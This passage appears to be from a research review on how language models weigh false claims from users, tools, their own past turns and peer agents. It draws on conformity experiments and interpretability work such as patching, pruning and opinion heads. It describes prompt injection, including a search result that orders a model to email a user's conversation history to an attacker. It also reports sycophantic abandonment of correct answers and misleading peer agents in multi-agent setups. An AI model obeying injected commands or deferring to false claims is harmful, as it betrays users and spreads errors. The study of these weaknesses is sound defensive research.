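| First | 0 of 24 | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 | Not tested |
| Second | Not tested | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Third | Not tested | Not tested | 57 of 60 | Not tested | 60 of 60 |

The second study repeated the main comparison, and the difference met the success criterion Bronder had set in advance (p = 0.0047). The size of the effect was less stable, as adoption of the tool result halved in four days under the same public settings. Bronder could not identify the cause.

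The first study also had 12 trials per condition in which the planted code matched the one Bronder had designated as correct. The model never saw that designation and could not tell these trials from the others, so it makes sense to combine them. Across all 36 trials per condition, the model followed the plain tool result in 25 and the one marked "unchecked" in 18. These combined figures leave open a modest benefit from the warning, although the trials with false codes alone suggest it was useless. The sample is too small to show whether the warning helped, and the marked result also differed from the plain one in its other fields and their order.

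The third study's design was more favorable to plain text. In the first message, Bronder told the model to inspect two records, one from the tool and one written directly into the user turn. The records had the same fields, and Bronder varied which one gave the item's code. The model adopted the code every time it came from the plain text and abstained three times when it came from the tool. With rates this close to 100%, the study could hardly have detected an advantage for the tool, but it does show that a claim can be fully effective without arriving as a tool result.

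Before these studies, Bronder ran a version with a tool that could check the code against a reliable source. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time, adopting none of the 96 false codes. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the tool's effect. It is still hopeful for systems in which checking is quick and inexpensive, though an agent may check less often if each check takes time or money.

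### Two results for earlier assistant turns

False text in earlier assistant turns produced a yield of 97.75% in Llama, while Claude Opus 5 adopted no false codes from such turns in 46 trials. The turns contained very different material in the two cases.

Llama read three arguments from named models, and the user then described them as unanimous. Opus 5 read a single statement of a code, with no reasons. The record it had just retrieved was for a different item, so nothing in the conversation showed how the assistant could have learned the code. Unlike a historical or philosophical claim, an invented code can't seem plausible without a record behind it.

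The answer formats also pushed the results in opposite directions, because Llama had to choose a letter while Opus 5 could abstain. In the first study, Opus 5 abstained in all 34 assistant-statement trials that Bronder could score, including those in which the code was correct. Without that option, the assistant's statement would have been its only clue, and Opus 5 might well have followed it.

These differences alone could explain the disagreement, but the choice of model may also matter. Opus 5 is much newer and more capable, and Shapira and colleagues found it unusually resistant to suggestions from any source. Testing both models on both tasks, with and without the option to abstain, would show how much the model matters. Without that test, neither result supports a general rule about how far models trust their own earlier turns.

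### Ranked instructions and unranked facts

Some developers train models to treat roles differently, but the training concerns instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) aimed to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text that a model will read. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the whole inbox. They ranked system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflicted and, where possible, to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

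In their main example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won a basketball game. One search result contains a command to email the user's conversation history to an attacker, and another gives the score as 121–105. The model is supposed to ignore the command and report the score. Both results have the lowest rank, so in this scheme a low rank is a reason to ignore a text's commands but not to doubt its claims.

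Later work keeps this focus. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) rewards models for putting system prompts ahead of user prompts that contradict them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction as a command that influences the model's behaviour, and describes the hierarchy as a rule for choosing which instruction to obey. The training is imperfect even for commands, since *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give lower-ranked requests too much weight.

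If the ranking also determined what models believe, false claims should persuade them more in a user turn than in a tool result. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the opposite in the Llama model they tested, and the recent models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a tool's answer more often than a user's opinion. This makes sense because search results are often accurate about facts such as who won a game, even though models shouldn't take instructions from them. But none of these experiments compared a model before and after hierarchy training, so such training may still have some effect on how models treat factual claims.

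Peer messages often combine claims and commands. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same message, such as a tool output, can be harmless information in one conversation and an implied command in another. A peer might make the claim "The director from the US is Wayne Wang" and add the command "Answer Wang so that our reports agree." If the second agent receives both as a tool result, hierarchy training might lead it to ignore the command but still accept the claim.

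Moving peer messages from user turns to tool results may therefore make it harder for a compromised agent to give orders but make honest mistakes more persuasive, as happened with Llama. Measurements of how a model handles false documents will also poorly predict how it handles peers' answers if the documents were in user turns and the answers arrive as tool results.

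## Agreement and dissent among several peers

In the running example, the second agent heard from one teammate. In a larger system, it might hear from six who all say Wang. A single false document cannot supply such agreement, which can be strong evidence depending on how the six came to agree.

### What a second source adds

In the earlier single-source case, a model gave A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.06, and a source that was right 80% of the time said B. The likelihood ratio was 12, which was too low to justify a switch. Suppose a second source, equally accurate, also says B. If the two are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, their ratios multiply:

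$$12 \times 12 = 144, \qquad \frac{0.06}{0.90} \times 144 = 9.6.$$

The model should now give B a probability of about 0.90 and A about 0.09, so it should switch.

If the second source merely copied the first, it would have said B whichever option was right. Its statement adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 12 for two copies or for two hundred. Many real cases lie in between. A second source that copies the first half of the time, and otherwise judges for itself, brings the ratio to

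$$12 \times \frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2/3} \approx 20.$$

The odds of B to A are then about 1.35, which only just favours switching.

The same scheme covers dissent. An independent source that supports A has a ratio of 1/12, so if $w$ sources support B and $r$ support A, the combined ratio is $12^{\,w-r}$. This depends only on the difference $w-r$, so three sources for B and one for A give the same ratio as two for B and none for A.

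Agents in one system are rarely independent. Hu and Qu point out that agents may share a model, a prompt or a retrieved page, in which case their agreement can be one piece of evidence repeated several times. Six agents that read the same false web page about Wang count as one source, as do six websites that copied one press release. Agreement therefore adds weight when the sources are independent, whether or not they are peer agents.

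### Copies and distinct speakers

A model that handled agreement well would ignore extra copies of a claim but respond to extra independent speakers. Hu and Qu compared the effects of repetition and extra speakers on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using two of their question sets. One version of the prompt repeated an unattributed line, "The answer is X," while the other attributed each line to a speaker with a different name. The table gives the harmful revision rates.

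| What the prompt contained | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unattributed line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

Repeated unattributed lines changed more answers than lines from distinct speakers at every length, and even six agreeing speakers changed fewer answers than a single unattributed line. Hu and Qu conclude that repeated text can pass for a majority. But the two conditions also differ in whether the prompt names a speaker, and that difference alone produced a 40-point gap with one line, before any repetition or agreement. From those starting points, adding five speakers raised the share of changed answers by 11 points, while adding five copies lowered it by 17. The models did respond more to added speakers than to added copies, as they should, but almost all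 of the 11-point gain came from the second speaker.

These rates are unreliable. The same two models, on the same question sets, abandoned 97.0% of their correct answers after six bare lines in Hu and Qu's test of source prefixes, compared with 74.7% here. A cleaner test of independence would also have one named person make the claim six times.

Schuster and colleagues ran a test of that kind with documents. The 13 models they tested normally favoured a government agency's table about a fictional subject over a contradictory one from a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the user's side in three ways and measured the shift in the models' preference in percentage points of answer probability.

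| What the researchers added | Average shift |
|---|---|
| A second user with an identical table, printed separately | 33.90 |
| The first user's table, printed a second time | 30.04 |
| A second user's name above the one existing table | 6.17 |

In the first two cases all the models switched to the social media version, and in the third they stayed with the agency. Nearly all the effect therefore came from printing the text twice. Adding a second user increased the effect by about 4 points when the text was repeated and about 6 when it was not. Some caution about identical tables from different users is sensible, since one may have copied the other. Printing one user's table twice shifted the models' preferences by 30 points, although the repetition deserves no extra weight.

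Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice weakened the bias but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also told it to consider credibility. The effect of repetition in the contest between agency and user fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. Because the facts were fictional, these results don't show that repetition can override what a model knows. Hu and Qu tested known answers, but only in two small models.

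### How many have to agree

Kumarappan and Mujoo also varied the number of jurors on each side, again testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They still measured "yield" from the model's internal state rather than its printed answers.

When four jurors appeared in a user turn, the yield was 80.25% if all four argued for the wrong answer and 12.75% if one of them argued for the right answer. With the same three-to-one split, the yield was 60.25% when the jurors appeared in the model's own earlier turns and 76.75% when they appeared in a tool result.

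Juries of five and six showed the same pattern in the user turn. Unanimous juries had yields of 80.5% and 78.0%, so adding a fifth and sixth juror did not meaningfully raise the yield. Juries with one dissenter had yields of 16.5% and 20.0%. A jury split five to one and a unanimous jury of four both have a majority lead of four. If the jurors were independent and equally accurate, the two juries would provide equally strong evidence, but their yields were 20.0% and 80.25%.

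In the assistant role the yield rose more gradually:

| Jurors for wrong and right answer | Lead | Share wrong | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2 and 3–3 | 0 | 50% | 6.50% in both |
| 3–2 | 1 | 60% | 33.00% |
| 4–2 | 2 | 67% | 55.75% |
| 3–1 | 2 | 75% | 60.25% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 80% | 71.00% |
| 5–1 | 4 | 83% | 74.25% |
| 4–0 | 4 | 100% | 97.50% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo explain these figures by the share of jurors who were wrong. The lead explains them almost as well, except in the last two rows, where the lead is the same but unanimity added 23 points.

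A model can reasonably keep its answer until the jurors are unanimous if those who agree are probably near-copies of one another, because five against one is then little stronger evidence than one against one. But this reasoning would apply wherever the jurors' text appears. The model resisted three against one in the user turn and gave way to it in the other two roles, although the evidence had hardly changed, so it cannot have judged the jurors' independence correctly in every role.

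The jump at unanimity was also smaller without the forced ending that made the model choose a letter, at about 32 points instead of 67. The user-turn yield was 19.75%, 24.00% and 36.25% with one, two and three wrong jurors, and 68.00% with a unanimous jury. Kumarappan and Mujoo varied the juror counts only for Llama. Gemma and Qwen seldom yielded even to a unanimous jury in the user turn, so the sharp threshold may be specific to Llama.

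### The line that announces agreement

A prompt can also state that its sources agree. When three unnamed "perspectives" argued for the wrong answer in a user turn, the yield was 35.75%. Adding a closing line stating that all three agreed on that answer raised the yield to 81.00%. Kumarappan and Mujoo take this to mean that the assertion of consensus accounts for most of the jury's effect, but their own variations on the closing line suggest a simpler explanation.

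| Line after the three perspectives | Yield |
|---|---|
| None | 35.75% |
| "Another AI model said the answer is X." | 40.25% |
| "4 out of 3 sources say the answer is X." | 54.50% |
| "100 out of 100 sources say the answer is X." | 64.75% |
| "Two AI models agree the answer is X." | 66.50% |
| "The correct answer is X." | 69.75% |
| "3 out of 3 sources say the answer is X." | 82.25% |

The closing line "The correct answer is X", which doesn't mention agreement, produced 34 of the 45 points. Much of the effect may come from stating the answer, since the prompt without a closing line gave three explanations but didn't state the answer separately. Mentioning agreement adds about 11 points.

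The flat statement was also nearly as effective without the perspectives. On its own it had a yield of 64.00%, compared with 30.25% for a claim that three models agreed, also without arguments. Part of this effect may be an artefact, because the forced ending repeated the statement's opening words, which the model could then complete by copying. The result still resembles Hu and Qu's main finding that a false answer is effective even when it isn't attributed to a speaker.

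Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that "3 out of 3" beat "100 out of 100" because it matched the three perspectives shown. That is plausible, but a count did not have to make sense to have an effect, since the impossible "4 out of 3" still added 19 points.

### One correct voice

Dissent produced the most encouraging result in the same study. Changing one of three jurors to the right answer reduced the yield from 75.75% to 5.25% in the user turn, from 97.75% to 24.50% in the assistant role, and from about 98% to 44.25% in a tool result. In the worked case, this change reduces the likelihood ratio from 1,728 to 12, so Bayes' rule also implies a large drop for a confident model.

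A dissenter that merely disagreed and named the right answer, without arguing for it, still brought the three yields down to 13.25%, 34.75% and 55.25%. The presence of a rival answer in the model's context seems to have mattered more than a reason to believe it.

Some of the protection attributed to the dissenter may come from the absence of the closing line, "All three models agree". That line would be false for a split jury, and the published prompts do not show how the message from a mixed jury ended. The three perspectives without a closing line had a yield of 35.75%, so if the researchers removed the line, the dissenter's own effect in the user turn might be nearer 30 points than 70. This estimate is rough because the perspectives also lacked the jurors' names. The same doubt applies to the jump between three and four wrong jurors.

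Correct lines gave models much less protection against wrong ones in Hu and Qu's main experiment. An even split of three right lines and three wrong ones should have changed nothing, but the six models abandoned 44.3% of their correct answers when the lines were unattributed and 39.6% when they were attributed to experts, compared with 19.7% after neutral filler. Gemma abandoned more correct answers after an even split of unattributed lines (57.9%) than after six wrong ones (42.0%). These figures come from a single ordering of the lines, so the wrong answer's position may have made it more persuasive.

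### Peers with a record

Weng and colleagues built the BenchForm test from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model first answers each question alone, then again after six simulated peers have all given the same answer. Under "Wrong Guidance" the peers are wrong, and under "Correct Guidance" they are right. Two further protocols begin with rounds of other questions. Under "Trust", the peers answer those rounds correctly and then answer the test question wrongly. Under "Doubt", they answer the earlier rounds wrongly and then the test question correctly. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

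The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three averages (23.5%, 31.3% and 47.2%) conformity rates, but the name does not fit the last column. Under Doubt, the peers' final answer is correct, so a model that gives up its own correct answer is disagreeing with the group. The model may be treating the peers' bad record as evidence against whatever they say, or the long history of wrong answers may disrupt its answer. Either way, the two highest rates in the table do not show deference to a majority.

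The Trust results are easier to interpret, because a good record is a sound reason to give a source more weight. In four of the five models, the peers' error did more harm after they had given a run of correct answers. For Llama 3 70B, the rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. There was no re-ask or filler control, so part of each figure may come from ordinary instability in the model's answers between two prompts.

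Smaller models could be far more compliant. Qwen2 7B gave up 95.3% of its correct answers when the six peers were wrong and corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers when they were right, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right.

Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority while keeping six peers in the prompt. Under Doubt, Llama 3 70B's rate fell from 69.9% with a unanimous group to 32.6% with a three–three split, and much of that drop came with the first dissenter. Under Trust, Qwen2 72B's rate instead rose from about 30% with a unanimous group to 39.9% with one dissenter.

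The dissenters in the two studies had different histories, which may explain why the second result appears to contradict the effect of Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter. Weng and colleagues created a dissenter under Trust by changing one peer's final answer to the right one and its earlier answers to wrong ones, so the model saw five peers with good records opposed by one with a bad record. Discounting that dissenter is reasonable, and its bad record may have made the other five look more reliable.

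### One agent that decides for the group

In many systems, one agent collects the others' opinions and gives the final answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with a "representative agent" and five peers. The representative received an answer and a rationale from each peer, in random order. Between zero and five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. In the main test, all six agents used the same model. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B, and the questions covered exam subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools.

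Most representatives largely maintained their accuracy against one or two misleading peers, but it collapsed when there were three. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% against five. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy declined steadily from the first misleading peer. A representative trained for step-by-step reasoning showed a similar weakness.

Each misleading peer replaced an honest one, so every replacement shifted the lead by two votes. If the misleading peers agree, the wrong side first gains a majority at the third replacement, and a plain majority vote would usually fail at the same point. The representative was supposed to add its own judgment to the vote, and a confident model in the worked case would have kept its answer against a lead of only one. However, Ko and colleagues report the accuracy of final answers instead of harmful revision, so the figures also include questions that the representative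 would have got wrong alone.

Two of their other tests varied the quality or length of the argument. Misleading peers did more harm when a more capable model wrote their messages. The researchers gave these peers no titles, so that any impression of expertise would come from the messages. A single misleading peer also did more harm when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. The longer message lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the social bias questions by about 3 to 4 percentage points. It lowered Qwen2.5 14B's by about 10 points on the questions that supplied enough information to settle the answer. Ko and colleagues compare the effect of length to that of adding adversaries, which seems fair for a second adversary but not for the third. A false document can be just as long and well written, so neither effect requires a group.

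### Would documents that agree do the same?

Agreement and dissent among peers probably affect a model in roughly the same way as agreement and dissent among documents. Schuster and colleagues found that a second agreeing document had a large effect, mostly because of repetition. This resembles the weak distinction between speakers and copies in Hu and Qu's test. In the earlier experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 kept its own answer far more often when one supporting passage accompanied the two that contradicted it.

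How many sources must agree before a model accepts a wrong answer is harder to predict. Llama yielded to three wrong jurors out of four when their answers arrived as tool results, but only to all four when the answers were in a user turn. Documents often arrive as tool results, whereas a developer may paste peers' answers into a user turn. An experiment that compared agreeing documents with agreeing peers in those usual places could therefore find a large difference caused only by the message role.

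None of these experiments compares agreeing documents with agreeing peers. To do so, a researcher could present the same false statements, with the same reasons, either as four documents or as four agents' answers. The role, the order and any closing line would stay fixed, and the model would be able to answer the questions correctly alone. The researcher would vary how many of the four sources are wrong and state whether they worked separately or relied on the same page. If documents and agents produced the same curve, the jump at unanimity would be a general response to agreement in context. If the jump appeared only with agents, the equal-response claim would fail for groups of sources, even if the model treated one peer and one document alike.

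## Which internal mechanisms respond to each source

Revision rates alone cannot test the shared-mechanism claim, so researchers have to change something inside the network and check which sources lose their influence.

### Tools for looking inside

Language models of the usual design, called transformers, process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, and each layer $\ell$ adds two terms to it:

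$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{feed-forward}^{(\ell)}.$$

The first term comes from the attention heads. Only they can carry information from "Wang", in the middle of the prompt, to the position where the model writes its answer. A feed-forward layer produces the second term by transforming the state at a single position. Earlier research has linked these layers to the facts a model learned in training.

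In activation patching, a researcher runs the model with and without the false claim, copies the internal state at one layer from the run without the claim into the run with it, and checks whether the right answer returns. This shows by which layer the claim has taken effect. Two sources of false claims could still act at the same layers through different attention heads.

In weight pruning, a researcher sets selected weights to zero and measures which behaviours change. If pruning weights selected from cases with one source also reduces another source's influence, the two effects depend on some of the same weights. The researcher has to rule out that pruning made the model worse at everything.

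### Where memory resists a document

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model keeps a wrong answer from memory although an accurate passage contradicts it, which is the opposite of the failure in the running example. They measured what share of each feed-forward layer's units was active while Llama 3 8B answered. Some middle and later layers were more active when the answer contradicted the passage than when it agreed.

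The two groups contained different questions, and the model's memory was wrong only in the first, so the extra activity might accompany errors of any kind. Huang and colleagues therefore also multiplied these layers' activity by a factor below 1, which made the contradicting answers less likely. This is better evidence that the layers help produce remembered answers, although general damage to the model could also make an answer less likely.

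The full method combines this suppression with further training that rewards using the passages. It improved faithfulness to the passages by an average of 6.17% on one benchmark and 54.63% on another, but these gains cannot be attributed to the suppression alone.

If these layers supply the remembered answer, "Richter" in the running example, then weakening them should make a model more likely to accept a claim from any source. A developer who used the method to make an agent follow its documents might also make it follow other agents' mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested the method on passages, not messages from other agents, so this remains a prediction.

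### Pruning weights chosen from user cases

Shapira and colleagues tested most directly whether models use the same internal mechanisms to respond to different sources. They searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights that support deference to users, removed those weights, and tested whether the models still responded to experts, references and tools.

For each model they collected 512 exchanges in which it gave up a correct answer because a user suggested a wrong one or doubted the right one. They then estimated how removing each weight $w$ would change the loss $\ell$, which is higher when the model finds a reply less likely:

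$$\Delta = -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the slope of the loss is −0.2, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1 and so make the deferential reply less likely. The researchers averaged this estimate over the 512 exchanges. They excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

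Targeted pruning reduced the share of answers that changed on new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network made almost no difference. The targeted pruning also reduced changes under kinds of pressure that weren't used to select the weights. When users argued for the wrong answer, Llama's rate fell from 89.7% to 55.4%.

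The pruned models also responded less to sources other than the user, although the selection data included none of them. The next table shows how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it named, before and after pruning. A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, and a shift of 3.63 by about 38.

| Model | Claim | Shift from user | Shift from reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Wrong answer, model right at first | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 6.49 → 3.88 (−40%) |
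| Llama | Right answer, model wrong at first | 5.91 → 2.95 (−50%) | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) |
| Qwen | Wrong answer, model right at first | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) | 24.97 → 15.91 (−36%) |
| Qwen | Right answer, model wrong at first | 19.06 → 13.29 (−30%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |

In every row, the two sources lost similar proportions of their influence. If the pruned weights had affected only deference to users, the values in the right-hand column should have barely changed. Pruning also has a drawback as a remedy, because the pruned models in the second and fourth rows accepted fewer useful corrections.

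General damage is an unlikely explanation. The pruned models scored within a few points of the original models on most tests of reading, knowledge and programming. They could also still learn from their prompts. In one test, the researchers replaced category names such as "positive" and "negative" with made-up labels whose meaning the model had to work out from a few examples. After pruning, Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on reviews and from 42% to 43% on news topics. Pruning therefore seems to have weakened the models' response to claims about the answer more than their general use of context.

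Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in the prompt, and compared the two sets of 1,000 weights.

| Sets compared | Shared weights, Llama | Shared weights, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| User cases, selected again from new samples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| User cases and reliable-source cases | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| User cases and plain factual questions | 1.0% | 0.7% |

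The first row shows the highest overlap to expect in practice, because even two searches for the same behaviour do not find identical weights. The overlap between users and reliable sources is a little under half of that. Two random sets of 1,000 weights would share almost none, so this overlap is far too large to be chance, but some weights may still serve mainly one source. Some of the weights that are not shared may instead reflect the different wording of the two sets of prompts.

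These results support a partly shared mechanism for responding to users, experts, references and tools. The references were one-sentence reports, such as "a standard authoritative textbook states that the answer is B", and a retrieved passage of several paragraphs might involve other weights. None of the sources was another language model. A bare "The answer is Wang" from a peer closely resembles the tested claims, so the pruning would probably reduce its influence too, but nobody has checked this in the pruned models.

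### The layers where a jury takes effect

The main evidence on peers comes from Kumarappan and Mujoo, who tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 questions. False testimony from three other models, placed in a user turn, lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.764. They then patched the model one layer at a time, replacing its state at the last position before the answer with the state from a run without the testimony.

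| Layer patched | Probability regained by the right answer |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | About 0 |
| 14 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.668 |
| 18 and later | About 0.74 (96.8% of the loss) |

Patching at layer 10 fails because later layers attend to the jury's text again. By layer 18 this no longer happens, so the jury's influence must reach the answer position mostly between layers 12 and 18. The layers at which recovery begins and levels off are more informative than the 96.8% figure, because patching the last layer would restore the answer by construction.

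Kumarappan and Mujoo also patched each layer's attention and feed-forward terms separately. At layer 17, restoring the attention term regained 0.547 of the probability, while restoring the feed-forward term regained nothing. Attention had to be involved because only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layers could have amplified the effect but apparently did not. The pattern was the same in Mistral 7B, at nearly the same layers.

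The window also stayed the same when the jury's text moved from the user turn to the model's own earlier turns, and when the number of wrong jurors changed. In a test on 50 questions, the researchers copied the internal state from runs with one correct dissenter into runs with a unanimous jury. Doing this at layers 14 to 18 raised the probability of the right answer from 0.176 to 0.599. The dissenter therefore seems to preserve the right answer at the same stage where a unanimous jury overturns it.

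The evidence that users also act at this stage is weaker. Kumarappan and Mujoo patched runs in which a user insisted on a wrong answer to 50 science and mathematics questions, and recovery again peaked at layer 18. They conclude that the user and the jury act through one circuit. But each layer contains many heads, so the two could act in the same range of layers through different components. On the humanities questions used for the main experiment, they place the first sign of the user's wrong answer at layer 27 and the jury's at layer 17. They do not report patching the user's claim on those questions.

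### Different features for different speakers

The network represents the speakers differently. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks an internal state into many features, each active for a limited kind of text. Some features became active when named models gave a wrong answer in a user turn, but not when the same text appeared in another role. Others responded mainly to the assistant or tool role.

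To test whether these features affected the model's answer, the researchers reset groups of them to their normal values on 50 questions. Resetting the features that the jury had increased lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 2.3 percentage points. Resetting the features that the jury had reduced, most of which normally respond to humanities questions, lowered that probability by 15.6 points.

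Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that social pressure suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning and does not switch on a special circuit for sycophancy. Their experiment supports the claim about suppression better than the claim that there is no special circuit. They reset the features at layer 19, just after the layers where the jury takes effect, so speaker features could already have affected the answer. Resetting both groups of features raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points, so it undid little of the harm. Still, the network may have recorded who spoke without this affecting the answer much.

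### The heads that carry a user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, narrowed the search from layers to individual attention heads, but only for messages from users. In one of their questions, the correct answer is D (helium), but the model switches from D to B (hydrogen) after the user says "I believe the answer is (B)".

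A head that matters in this switch might carry the user's opinion or just retrieve the letter the model is about to give. To distinguish the two, Chen and colleagues added a version without an opinion in which the labels of hydrogen and helium are swapped. The correct letter is now B, so the output changes in the same way without sycophancy.

They patched both versions with states from the original question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching began to undo the user's influence at about layer 12, but the label swap only at layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the answer position before the model selects an answer. A small group of "opinion heads" in the earlier layers carried the opinion and had little to do with the label swap. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion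 was spread over more heads.

Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the model answered without options, when the user objected in a second turn and proposed another answer, and when the user described the answer without naming it. In the last case, the user believed the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Hu and Qu's experiments with bare assertions left open whether models merely repeat an answer that appears in the prompt. Literal copying cannot explain the description result, because the description does not contain the word "hydrogen".

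Only four of the ten heads were the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Some of the heads that mattered only in this case encoded the model's original answer and appeared to suppress it. The content of a message can therefore affect which heads respond, even when the speaker stays the same. A teammate's "I doubt it" may act on the second agent through different heads than "It's Wang" would, so a comparison of sources has to keep constant whether the message proposes an answer.

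This also complicates the pruning result, because Shapira and colleagues used a mixture of suggestions and doubts to select which weights to prune. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a user's doubt about a correct answer by only 11%, compared with 35% for a wrong suggestion. In Qwen, the two reductions were similar, at 39% and 42%. The 1,000 pruned weights may well belong to more than one mechanism.

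### Apparent conflicts over where it happens

Other research on users seems to place the critical stage later than Kumarappan and Mujoo do. They cite *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) as finding a late-layer shift when a single user states an opinion, and they contrast it with the earlier effect of their jury. If user messages did take effect in later layers than peer messages, that would seriously weaken the claim that both work through the same mechanism.

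Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that the apparent gap between users and peers may come from comparing the stage where an opinion starts to affect the model with the later stage where it shows in the answer. They used the logit lens, which reads the state at an intermediate layer as though it were the final one, to see which answer the model favours there. The right and wrong answers separated only after layer 16, which they say replicates Wang and colleagues' finding. Patching revealed the user's influence several layers earlier, when the logit lens could not yet read it.

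In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a user's opinion and a jury's answer seem to arrive at similar layers, the opinion starting at about layer 12 and the jury's answer between layers 12 and 14. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so a difference of a layer or two means little. The similarity also doesn't show that the same attention heads carry both.

A second apparent conflict concerns the word "sycophancy". Chen and colleagues say that *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, and Kumarappan and Mujoo say it found distinct directions in the network's activity for different kinds of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' work fits this distinction, since pruning reduced their models' deference on factual questions but did not consistently reduce flattery. Llama's average score for excessive positivity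 in feedback was 49.4% before pruning and 49.9% after.

These results count against a single mechanism for everything people call sycophancy. A remedy that reduces flattery may therefore have no effect on whether an agent accepts a teammate's wrong answer. However, the results compare different behaviours rather than different sources, so a model could still use the same mechanism to respond to false factual claims from any source.

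### Whether preference training is to blame

Many researchers trace sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that people prefer. Shapira and colleagues note that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. Training can therefore reward a model for agreeing with a user's mistake. If deference to peers had the same origin, models trained without RLHF should resist a jury of peers.

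Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, using three versions of the jury. They kept only questions that both versions of a model answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. The base model yielded at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Mistral. When the jury was placed in the model's own earlier turns, the Qwen base model yielded 92.0% of the time and the tuned version 37.9%.

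A model can therefore follow a jury without preference training. But "at least as often" includes ties, such as Qwen's 4.8% before and after tuning when the jury was in the user turn. Even when both models pass the 0.8 threshold, the base model could also be less confident in its answers than the tuned model, which would make the base model more likely to adopt the jury's answer.

The comparison is less informative about RLHF itself. Tuned models learn first from example replies and then from human preferences, so the first stage could have reduced yielding by more than the second increased it. All 12 comparisons also used juries, so they provide no evidence about whether preference training makes models defer to *users*, which is the usual explanation of sycophancy.

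The result is therefore compatible with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026), whose first author also led the pruning study. Kumarappan and Mujoo summarise that paper as a formal demonstration that RLHF amplifies a tendency already present in the base model. Li and colleagues compared models before and after tuning and also found no simple answer about users.

Tuning could increase deference to users while reducing deference to juries. To find out, researchers would have to present the same claim, once from a user and once from a peer, to a base model, a model trained only on example replies, and the final model.

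### One intervention on three sources

None of the four studies runs the same intervention on users, documents and peers in one model.

| Study | Intervention | Users | Documents | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Weakening feed-forward layers | No | Yes | No |
| Shapira and colleagues | Removing weights | Yes | One-sentence reports only | No |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Patching layers | Yes, on 50 questions | No | Yes |
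| Chen and colleagues | Patching and switching off heads | Yes | No | No |

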